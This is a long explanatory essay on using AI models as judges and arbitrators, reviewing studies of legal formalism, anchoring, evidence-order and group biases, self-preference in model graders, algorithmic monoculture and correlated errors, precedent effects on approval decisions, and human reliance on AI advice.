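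### Sympathy for one side

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case adapted from a real one. They separately varied whether each judge read about a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant, and whether the precedent supported the lower court's ruling or went against it.

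The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share who upheld the ruling differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy, and never mentioned the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges (the original abstract says 32). The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character didn't. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning it decides by the stated legal rule, without weighing sympathy or facts the rule leaves out.

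Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, they report that the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

A much larger comparison found the same rigidity in other models. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. Models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's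 decision, made them somewhat less formalist, so Posner and Saran's failure with GPT-4o may not apply to every model and case. But the models remained far more rigid than people.

An arbitrator who told a model to apply the café's contract could therefore get a very different award from one who told it to reach a fair result. Katz and Zamir also found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, although it does affect people's. If that holds for real cases, a duty to give reasons may constrain a human arbitrator much more than a model.

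There is much less evidence about judges than about models. Only about sixteen judges read about each war-crimes defendant. If judges in general would uphold the ruling half the time, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of √(0.25/16 + 0.25/16), or about 18 percentage points. A gap of 45 points is 2.5 times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 points.

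Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, later gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident and found no sign that they favoured the more sympathetic side. With about thirty judges in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 20 points. Still, the claim that judges rule for the people they like relies heavily on one small earlier experiment.

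### GPT-5 and the car accident

Posner and Saran gave the car accident case to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, for a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. The parties lived in one state and the accident happened in another, so the court had to decide which state's law governed the claim. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.

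The table gives the share of decisions that followed the law. The figures come from *AI jako soudce*, an article about the paper in the Czech magazine Computertrends.

| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Choosing between the two states at random would have scored about 50 per cent, so the judges did badly, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did no better. Changing which party was more sympathetic made no significant difference to the judges or to GPT-5, according to a French press account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. GPT-5 was therefore better than the judges at applying the law, but no better at resisting sympathy.

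GPT-5's perfect score covers eight versions of one dispute, which differed in the court, the place of the accident and the sympathetic party. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment three years before GPT-5 came out, so its training data may have included a discussion of the experiment. Nobody has shown that it did, and GPT-4.1, which also came out after the experiment, scored only 50 per cent. A new dispute with a different answer would be a better test.

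### Is the rule-follower the better judge?

Posner himself doubts it. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes a passage in which he and Saran call the apparent weakness of human judges "actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. In the same passage, they argue that because GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

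Experienced judges are presumably better than students at running a hearing or deciding which witness to believe. But they may still be worse at ignoring legally irrelevant facts, which is the one thing the war-crimes experiment measured.

It would also be easier to believe the judges used discretion wisely if they had admitted using it. A judge who thinks a rule is unjust can say so in the ruling, and a higher court can then agree or disagree. The judges in the war-crimes case wrote about precedent instead. If they were showing mercy, they hid it, so a prosecutor reading the ruling could not have challenged it on appeal.

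Sympathy doesn't explain why judges departed from the law in the car accident case. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports some bias towards plaintiffs, the people bringing the claims. It also found that judges who should have used South Dakota's modern standard tended to apply the older rule about the place of the accident, which looks more like habit than justice. According to Computertrends, Posner and Saran suggest more charitably that a standard leaves judges some freedom, so apparent inconsistency may reflect a deliberate effort to avoid a bad outcome. The "correct" answer in South Dakota also depends on how Spamann and Klerman read the standard, and a judge could reasonably read it differently.

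The missing reasons in the war-crimes case may help explain why models are formalists. Posner argues that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influenced the judges who wrote them. He and Saran suggest that developers may also have trained models to respect the rule of law. Katz and Zamir's results show that models can abandon a rule when a user tells them to do justice. The models lacked the ability, or perhaps just the training, to give some weight to both the rule and justice.

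Whether this is a fault depends on the dispute. Posner and Saran doubt there are many cases where strict rule-following is desirable and emotion might cloud a judge's view. They may be giving too little weight to small commercial claims like the café's, where both sides could have bargained for a more forgiving contract. The case for bending a rule is stronger in criminal trials, as is the case for mercy.

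### What short written cases leave out

Experimenters give every participant the same agreed facts and usually one clear legal issue, but the café's arbitrator would have to work out what happened from incomplete emails and two conflicting statements. A model may easily disregard an irrelevant paragraph about a defendant's good character, yet still be swayed if one party's emails sound more reasonable throughout. However, a model that reads only documents never meets either party, which removes one source of sympathy.

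Small changes to an experiment can also undo its result. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) examines experiments that supporters cite as evidence that models can interpret legal texts, and concludes that the results are brittle and often arbitrary. Its criticism is more about interpretation than sympathy, but a test of sympathy that uses only one wording has the same weakness.

Sentencing experiments have a different problem, because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. Every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did, and it suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

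The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The judges' distance from their own average measures only their noise, so a consistent model can be closer to that average than they are while sharing all their biases or adding a moderate one of its own. The five arbitrators in the café example had an average award of 104 and were typically 20.8 away from it. A model that always awarded 85 would be only 19 away, so it would pass this test, even though the correct award was 100 and the model would underpay the café every time. The study is good evidence that models reduce noise, which Katz and Zamir also found.

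### Dice, answer order and reworded puzzles

The dice experiment on sentencing has a new version for machines. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev 1.13.0, a model that reads a written case and returns a choice or a score with probabilities instead of text. They collected 41,500 responses between 30 September and 5 October 2026. In one task, Jev read about a shoplifting case after a sentence reporting the sum of two dice, then rated the right punishment on a scale from three to nine months. The researchers calculated

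implied sentence = sum of (months × probability Jev gave to that sentence)

Jev's implied sentence was 6.25 months when the dice came to three and 6.55 months when they came to nine. That difference is 0.3 months, compared with about 2.5 months for the legal professionals in the original experiment, so Jev's bias looks about an eighth the size of theirs.

But the lawyers threw the dice to set the prosecutor's demand, whereas Jev only read that somebody had thrown two dice. A number presented as the prosecutor's demand is probably harder to ignore. Jev also spread its probabilities widely over the scale, and a model that gave every sentence an equal chance would have an implied sentence of exactly six months whatever the dice showed. This spread may have kept the effect small. Still, the experiment shows that adding obviously irrelevant information to a file can affect a model's judgement.

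Jev avoided several other well-known human errors. It answered nine trick questions correctly every time. It refused to invest in an unattractive project in all 2,000 responses, even when told that money had already gone into it. People often continue with such projects to avoid wasting what they have spent.

The order of the options had a much larger effect. In one task, Jev chose between two equally costly safety programmes, one that eliminated a single risk and one that prevented more harm overall. It picked the programme that prevented more harm 99.6 per cent of the time when that programme was listed second, but only 65.6 per cent of the time when it was listed first, with nothing else changed. A 34-point swing would be alarming if a model were choosing from a list of possible awards.

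Jev's most serious failure was on a rule of probability. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

People often break this rule when the extra detail makes a story more convincing. The café might claim that the joiner was late because he had taken a better-paid job. That can't be more probable than the claim that he was late, but it may sound more believable because it gives a motive.

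Psychologists usually test the rule by asking whether someone is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev got the well-known version right in all 500 responses. When Imperatrice and colleagues adapted it, Jev got it wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. They then wrote 30 more versions, and Jev broke the rule in 54 per cent of responses. It was always right on eleven versions and always wrong on nine. On two versions, reversing the order of the answers raised its score from 0 to 100 per cent.

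This shows how misleading a familiar test can be, though it doesn't prove that Jev had memorised the famous version. It also shows that asking one question 500 times measures how stable the answer is, not how well a model handles questions of that type. GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident case has the same limitation.

Jev's probabilities often changed even when its choices stayed the same. People tend to choose a certain outcome over a gamble when the options are described as gains, and to gamble when the same options are described as losses. In the original human study, changing the wording from gains to losses reduced the share choosing certainty from 72 to 22 per cent. Jev's share fell only from 100 to 97 per cent, but the average probability it gave to the gamble rose by 34 points. In an adapted version, the change of wording lowered that probability by 11 points.

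Such shifts matter if software acts on the probability. Suppose a small-claims service automatically issued an award whenever the model was at least 80 per cent confident and sent other cases to a person. A change of wording that lowered the model's confidence from 83 to 77 per cent would send the case to a person, even though the model still favoured the same party.

### Anchors and evidence order in language models

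Jev returns scores and choices, so its faults may not carry over to a language model that writes out its reasoning. But conventional language models also respond to anchors. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average in those runs. GPT-4.1's average grade fell by 0.41 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71, and the share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

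The models didn't know the earlier score was random, and a sensible grader might give some weight to a colleague's view. The prompt also stated how many attempts the writer had made, so the score may not account for the whole effect. But the models also followed previous judgements that were wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues took real business data that people had labelled correctly, and showed the models a wrong label as an earlier verdict. This prevented 48 per cent of the corrections the models would otherwise have made and turned about 10 per cent of their correct judgements into errors.

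Telling a model to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the effect on grades, and neither did asking it to reason step by step. Model size didn't predict the effect either. Among three Llama models, the smallest showed a large effect and the middle one almost none. Kapetanovic and colleagues also cite work by Cheung and colleagues on moral decisions, in which a change of framing shifted models' responses by 45 per cent and people's by 5 per cent.

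The order of evidence is a more direct concern for courts. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, varying whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first and whether the model had to judge guilt partway through. The order clearly affected GPT-4o but affected GPT-5.2 less, which suggests that newer models may be improving. Judging guilt partway through also affected both models, though the pattern for GPT-4o differed from the one seen in people. Carefully written prompts didn't reliably remove either effect.

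The American Arbitration Association's system analyses a case issue by issue before it drafts an award, so it may have a similar weakness. An early conclusion that the café changed the drawings could bias its analysis of the lost sales. Nobody has published a test of this.

Some of these biases are easier to control in a model than in a person. A service could run the café's case twice, once with the café's statement first and once with the joiner's, and send it to an arbitrator if the awards differed. It could also hide the amount the café demanded until the model had proposed a figure, whereas an arbitrator who has already seen the amount can't forget it. Both precautions would cost little.

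### Names, sex and ethnicity

A swap test can also reveal group bias if only the person's name changes. One researcher described such a test of hiring decisions in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank. He gave 22 language models pairs of résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that the men and women had identical qualifications overall. An unbiased model would have picked women about half the time. All 22 picked women more often than that, whatever the profession, and adding a gender field strengthened the preference.

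This result isn't what we would expect if models simply repeated old prejudices from their training text. The researcher says it's unclear whether the lean comes from patterns in that text, including the effects of efforts to promote diversity. The experiment had no human recruiters, so it can't show whether the models were more or less biased than the people they would replace.

The models also strongly favoured whichever résumé came first, which can hide a gender bias. If a model slightly prefers women but has a much stronger preference for the first résumé, it will pick the first of two equally good candidates both before and after their names are swapped. It would then have picked one woman and one man, so the test would show no gender bias. The bias might reappear when one candidate was slightly better, or when software scored each candidate separately. A fair test therefore has to vary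 the order as well as the names, and include unequal candidates.

Imperatrice and colleagues found much smaller differences when they asked Jev to set an opening price for a car buyer. They used 125 names that Americans associate with White, Black or Hispanic men or women, then repeated the test with the buyer's ethnicity and gender stated. The group averages differed by about $20 at most, on a car priced at nearly $30,000. The only statistically clear ethnic gap was $12.30 in favour of Black customers, and it appeared when the prompt stated the buyer's ethnicity. Ayres and Siegelman's 1995 study of human car sales, which inspired the test, found discrimination against Black buyers.

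On this task, Jev looks fairer than the salespeople. But every buyer was a 30-year-old bank systems analyst from an affluent part of Chicago, with their own financing. Those details include most of what a prejudiced seller might otherwise guess from a name. Jev might treat people less equally if it knew nothing about their income, but the researchers didn't test that.

Results from sexual assault cases are less reassuring. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* tests GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024, in an experiment previously run on human mock jurors. The cases varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than people and needed more persuading to find a defendant guilty, but they also showed some of the same psychological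 biases. Needing more persuasion is itself a lean in the defendant's favour. It would protect some innocent defendants and acquit some guilty ones, and an accuracy score can't show which of those matters more.

### A preference for text from related models

Models can also favour other models from the same developer or line, a group that no human judge would recognise. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues identified this bias in 2023 in models that compare two written answers. The models also favoured longer answers and answers in a particular position.

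If this carried over to arbitration, the café could gain an advantage if the right company's chatbot wrote its statement. The joiner, who wrote his own in two short paragraphs, might be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the counter. The experiments concerned answers to chatbot users, so this is a risk to test for and not a known fault of AI arbitrators. The bias would be hard to spot by reading awards, because a well-organised statement can also deserve to win.

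*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proposes a correction that starts from the difference between a model's confidence and human preferences. For a given group of answers and range of confidence,

bias = | average of (human preference − model's confidence) |

Human preference is scored as 1 if people chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident that answers from its own model family are better, but people prefer those answers only 65 per cent of the time. The bias is 15 percentage points, and software can reduce the model's confidence to correct for it. In tests on five sets of comparisons, the method reduced this bias and made the model's predictions more accurate.

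Applying it to legal disputes would be harder. It needs a large collection of cases with human decisions, and the corrected model would copy any bias in those decisions.

### Which biases fall, which persist and which are new

Replacing a judge with a recent model would probably reduce noise and the influence of sympathy. Less sympathy is an improvement only where the rule should be followed strictly. Anchoring and the effects of evidence order would persist. They might be weaker in the newest models, but results vary too much between models to rely on that. Group bias would also persist, though it might favour different people. The model would also introduce new problems, such as preferring text written by related models and failing every time on a reworded version of a famous puzzle that it solves perfectly.

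The choice of model would also introduce a bias that the parties might not expect. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five leading models about whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity when the other side could receive full compensation. Economists often defend breaking the contract, while others think a promise should be kept. For users who weren't lawyers, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9 per cent of the time.

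The experiment tested advice, not awards, so it doesn't show how either model would rule on a late counter. But if the joiner had delayed the café's order to take a better-paid job, the two models might treat his conduct very differently, each very consistently. If the café and the joiner had agreed to "an AI arbitrator" without asking which model it used, they could have accepted a view of contract law that neither had considered.

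## Does shared use of models narrow views and repeat the same errors?

The café may not care which model decides its dispute, as long as the award is about right. But if most arbitrators, courts and employers rely on the same few models, one model's mistake could be repeated across many of their decisions. When several deciders make the same mistake on the same cases, their errors are called correlated, and a second opinion from a decider who shares the error won't catch it.

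Suppose three reviewers vote on an award, and each is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel is therefore wrong in 10.4 per cent of cases, about half as often as a single reviewer. If all three copy one model, the panel is wrong in 20 per cent.

Sharing a model matters even more to someone who needs only one success. If five employers each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant and decide independently, all five will reject her about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵), compared with 20 per cent if they all use one model with the same error rate.

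Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose that with probability ρ the deciders all copy one model, and that otherwise they err independently. Then ρ is the correlation between any two deciders' errors.

| ρ | Panel of three is wrong | All five employers reject a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 11.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.1 barely affects the panel, but it makes rejection by all five employers about sixty times as likely. Qualified applicants receive an average of one wrong rejection each in every row, but with a shared model, four in five receive none and the rest receive all five.

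### What a shared algorithm does to a market

Economists and computer scientists call the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can make firms worse off even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the ones it replaces.

A simplified version with invented figures shows how. Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three candidates worth 10, 6 and 0. Each firm's own software ranks the candidates correctly half the time and at random otherwise, while a shared product ranks them correctly 51.3 per cent of the time. Each firm does better with the shared product, whatever the other firm uses. But the average hire is worth less when both use it (6.701) than when both use their own software (6.708), because when the first firm overlooks the best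 candidate, a second firm with its own software has a separate chance to rank her first.

The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can get in a related hiring model, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But the same people can lose every time even when overall welfare stays high. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenisation.

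Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm needn't leave more people without work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 won't get one, whatever software the employers use. A candidate whom every employer ranks second loses the first job but gets the next one. A shared algorithm could exclude a whole ethnic group if it ranked all the group's members last, but the bias would be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in 90.

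This reply works for jobs because their number is roughly fixed. Asylum grants and insurance payouts have no similar limit. If a shared model undervalues claims like the café's, the money stays with the joiner and doesn't go to another café. Most disputes get only one decision, though, so a shared model does the most damage in court when the appeal judge relies on it too.

Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that a monoculture would stop people from discovering better options. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each person taking the one with the better record so far. When everyone saw all the earlier results, they identified the better option less often than when they were split into groups that saw only their own results. An unlucky start can put everyone off the better option, but separate groups are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. Similarly, if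 all courts read late-delivery clauses the same way, nobody will find out whether another reading would cause fewer disputes.

### Applicants whom one vendor's software always rejected

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring software that predates modern chatbots. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics that scored applicants on how they played online games. The software recommended against 42 per cent of applications on average, and a person was unlikely to look at those further.

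Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten. If each position had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's own rejection rate, and still found significantly more people rejected from every position than chance would produce. They also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Those firms' rejections were roughly independent of one another.

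The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor. The earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and independent employers would all tend to reject the weak ones. Suppose independent employers reject half the applicants 20 per cent of the time and the other half 64 per cent of the time. The average is still 42 per cent, but about 0.6 per cent of applicants would be rejected all ten times. That is far below 4 per cent, so differences in ability may explain only part of the gap, but a baseline that ignores them is too low.

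Applicants also couldn't retake the games for 330 days, so different scoring models worked from the same results. Employers who ran one CV through several language models would create a similar dependence on a single source. But when pymetrics scored a sample of 939 applicants against 495 of its models, at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant, so nobody in the sample was rejected by all of them.

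The records also show how an overall bias test can miss discrimination. Under American guidance, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. No racial group fell below that line across all positions combined, but Black applicants fell below it by a statistically significant margin in 10.6 per cent of individual positions. A court could make the same mistake if it tested a drafting tool only on its average across all types of case.

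### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models helps avoid these problems only if the models err on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

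Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. The test questions may explain some of this similarity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may fail mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would also make errors look similar, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

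The 60 per cent figure is also of little use for disputes with only two possible winners, because two models that both pick the wrong side necessarily agree. For these disputes we need to know how often both models are wrong on the same case, which the figure doesn't measure.

Another of their tests is closer to setting an award. Twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared a quarter of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. If someone averages n equally noisy ratings with correlation ρ, the number of independent ratings they are worth is

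n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between models' errors is 0.65, an arbitration service that paid for twenty models would get the equivalent of about 1.5 independent opinions. The real correlation may be lower, because whenever the human rater misjudged a CV, the models would all have appeared to err together.

The results are also a warning against using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A second model reviewing a draft award could approve a mistake for the same reason.

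Human decision-makers aren't independent either. Hedden and Raghavan point to evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A fair comparison would measure the correlation among human arbitrators and among models on the same files. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the correlation among people, and the models they studied date from 2024 or earlier.

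A more varied set of models can also make more mistakes if each model is less accurate. Three independent reviewers who are each wrong in 30 per cent of cases reach a wrong majority in 21.6 per cent, which is worse than one reviewer who is wrong in 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues found something similar in a simulated job market. Employers hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models.

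In the simulation, employers' use of models helped applicants in some ways and hurt them in others. When twenty employers each interviewed a quarter of applicants, only 0.3 per cent of applicants got no interview if employers chose at random, but around 20 per cent got none if each employer used a randomly chosen model. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. When each employer had one job to fill, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the employers used the same model. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage. Sending thirty applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find work when employers shared a model, but seven times as likely when they chose at random.

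### Similar answers to open questions

Models may also narrow the range of ideas on questions that have no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between answers from a single model was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

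In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will be similar anyway. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that took up the same request with different ideas. These pairs scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

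Different models often produce the same ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, and the study did not measure how often they would choose it now. Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on other creative tasks and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

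Writing metaphors is very different from reaching verdicts, but models also varied less than people when Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked them about legally reasonable quantities. Models still disagree on some questions, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did when they gave conflicting advice on breaking contracts. They may agree a lot on questions of fact and little on some questions of value, so a study of one kind of question can't show how much they agree on the other.

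Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to reject the most obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. An arbitrator who asks for an unusual reading of a contract may therefore get a less predictable answer, but shouldn't assume that the model has covered every reasonable reading.

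Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that relying on similarly trained models narrows the ideas people express in public. The similarity studies support only the claim that models write similar things. They did not measure whether people adopt what models write, which would have to happen for people's views to narrow.

### Do old decisions repeat themselves?

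A refund desk or insurer can give a model similar past cases along with its written rules. If the model copies the outcomes of those cases, an early mistake could spread to later decisions, which then guide future ones. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar benefits.

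In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The rules guaranteed refunds only for under two hours of play but allowed discretion beyond that. The researchers showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, three near-copies of the request with recorded decisions. It refused the refund six times out of six when those decisions were "deny" and granted it six times out of six when they were "approve", with everything else unchanged.

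The average effect was smaller but still large. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved 65 borderline requests under the researchers' paraphrases of nine real policies. Without past cases, it approved 55 per cent.

| Decisions recorded on the three past cases | Past facts supported approval | Past facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
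| All "deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 42 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the effect on the same requests was 33 points. But past cases whose facts deserved approval made the model stricter, perhaps because the new request looked weak beside them. This effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved, so the model wasn't simply correcting lenient decisions.

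A rough calculation suggests that most old decisions would lose their influence over time. Averaging the two columns, DeepSeek approved 59 per cent of requests after three approvals and 17 per cent after three denials. Suppose the effect is proportional to the share of approvals in the record, and each round of decisions becomes the record for the next:

approval rate next round = 17% + 42% × approval rate this round

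When the record starts with only denials, the approval rate rises to 17, 24 and then 27 per cent. When it starts with only approvals, the rate falls to 59, 42 and then 35 per cent. Both settle at about 29 per cent, so on average the starting point stops mattering. That final rate is well below the 55 per cent without past cases. But for requests like the game refund, the record decided the outcome every time, so later decisions could keep repeating the first one.

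The danger is greatest when past cases are nearly identical to the new one. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approvals by only 9 points. The effect also seems smaller on clear cases, though the researchers tested clear cases only with past cases based on other requests. A bad record is therefore a greater risk for a company that handles thousands of almost identical complaints than for an arbitrator whose disputes all differ.

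Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again from its facts before they showed it. When a quarter of the recorded decisions were wrong, this removed most of the distortion they caused. But the checking model made mistakes too, and these also distorted new decisions.

Human judges also follow past decisions, often because the law requires it. But the refund model was instructed to apply the written rules to the request, so a wrongly recorded denial should have had no authority over its decision. A company could find out how much its own records of past cases affect a model's decisions by running some requests with and without them.

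### Summarising a group's views

Models can also help people express views they already hold. *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes platforms such as Polis, where people comment and vote on each other's comments. Software then maps where they agree and disagree, and which groups they form. A minority view appears on the map even if it would never be a model's most likely answer.

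*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested messages to people arguing about politics online. Users could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak. Neither side's policy positions changed. Help with wording therefore doesn't have to push people towards the same opinion, at least in a single conversation.

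Collecting a group's views differs from supplying the model's own in where the views come from and who can reject the result. If a model drafts a settlement from what the café and the joiner each say they could accept, both can correct it, and neither is bound until they agree. Their agreement also tests whether the model understood them. If the model decides how much to award for late delivery, the figure comes from its training and its reading of the file, and the loser can't refuse it.

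A model that only drafts settlements can still influence them. Suppose the café would accept anything above $2,000 and the joiner would pay anything up to $3,000. Both would accept either $2,100 or $2,900, so their agreement can't show whether the model favours one side. If thousands of mediators used a model that always proposed the lower figure, every customer would agree to the settlement but receive $800 less than under the higher one.

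## How judges, doctors and recruiters respond to AI advice

Decision support depends on people following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. For example, a mediator who noticed that the model always proposed the lower figure could raise that figure.

People can rely on AI advice too much or too little. Automation bias means following the AI's recommendations unchecked or missing problems the AI didn't flag. For example, an arbitrator could sign a draft award with the wrong figure, or not notice that the draft leaves out the second change to the café's drawings. Under-use means ignoring or rejecting good advice. A general warning to be sceptical would reduce automation bias but increase under-use, so it matters which is more common. Most of the evidence about judges concerns older risk scores and points to under-use. Doctors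 using language models have shown signs of both.

### When an override helps

An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of the two is right when they disagree, so each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If a judge overrides a share d of all cases, and is right in a share q of those overrides, then compared with always following the machine

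change in accuracy = d × q − d × (1 − q) = d × (2q − 1)

A judge's overrides improve on the model's accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a judge overrides it in 100. If she is right in 40 of those, she corrects 40 mistakes but makes 60 new ones, and accuracy falls from 80 to 78 per cent.

When a judge and a model agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. A judge who is less accurate than the model is therefore wrong in most of their disagreements. She can still do better than the model, but only by deferring to it in most disagreements and overriding it when she has a particular reason, such as a fact the model didn't have.

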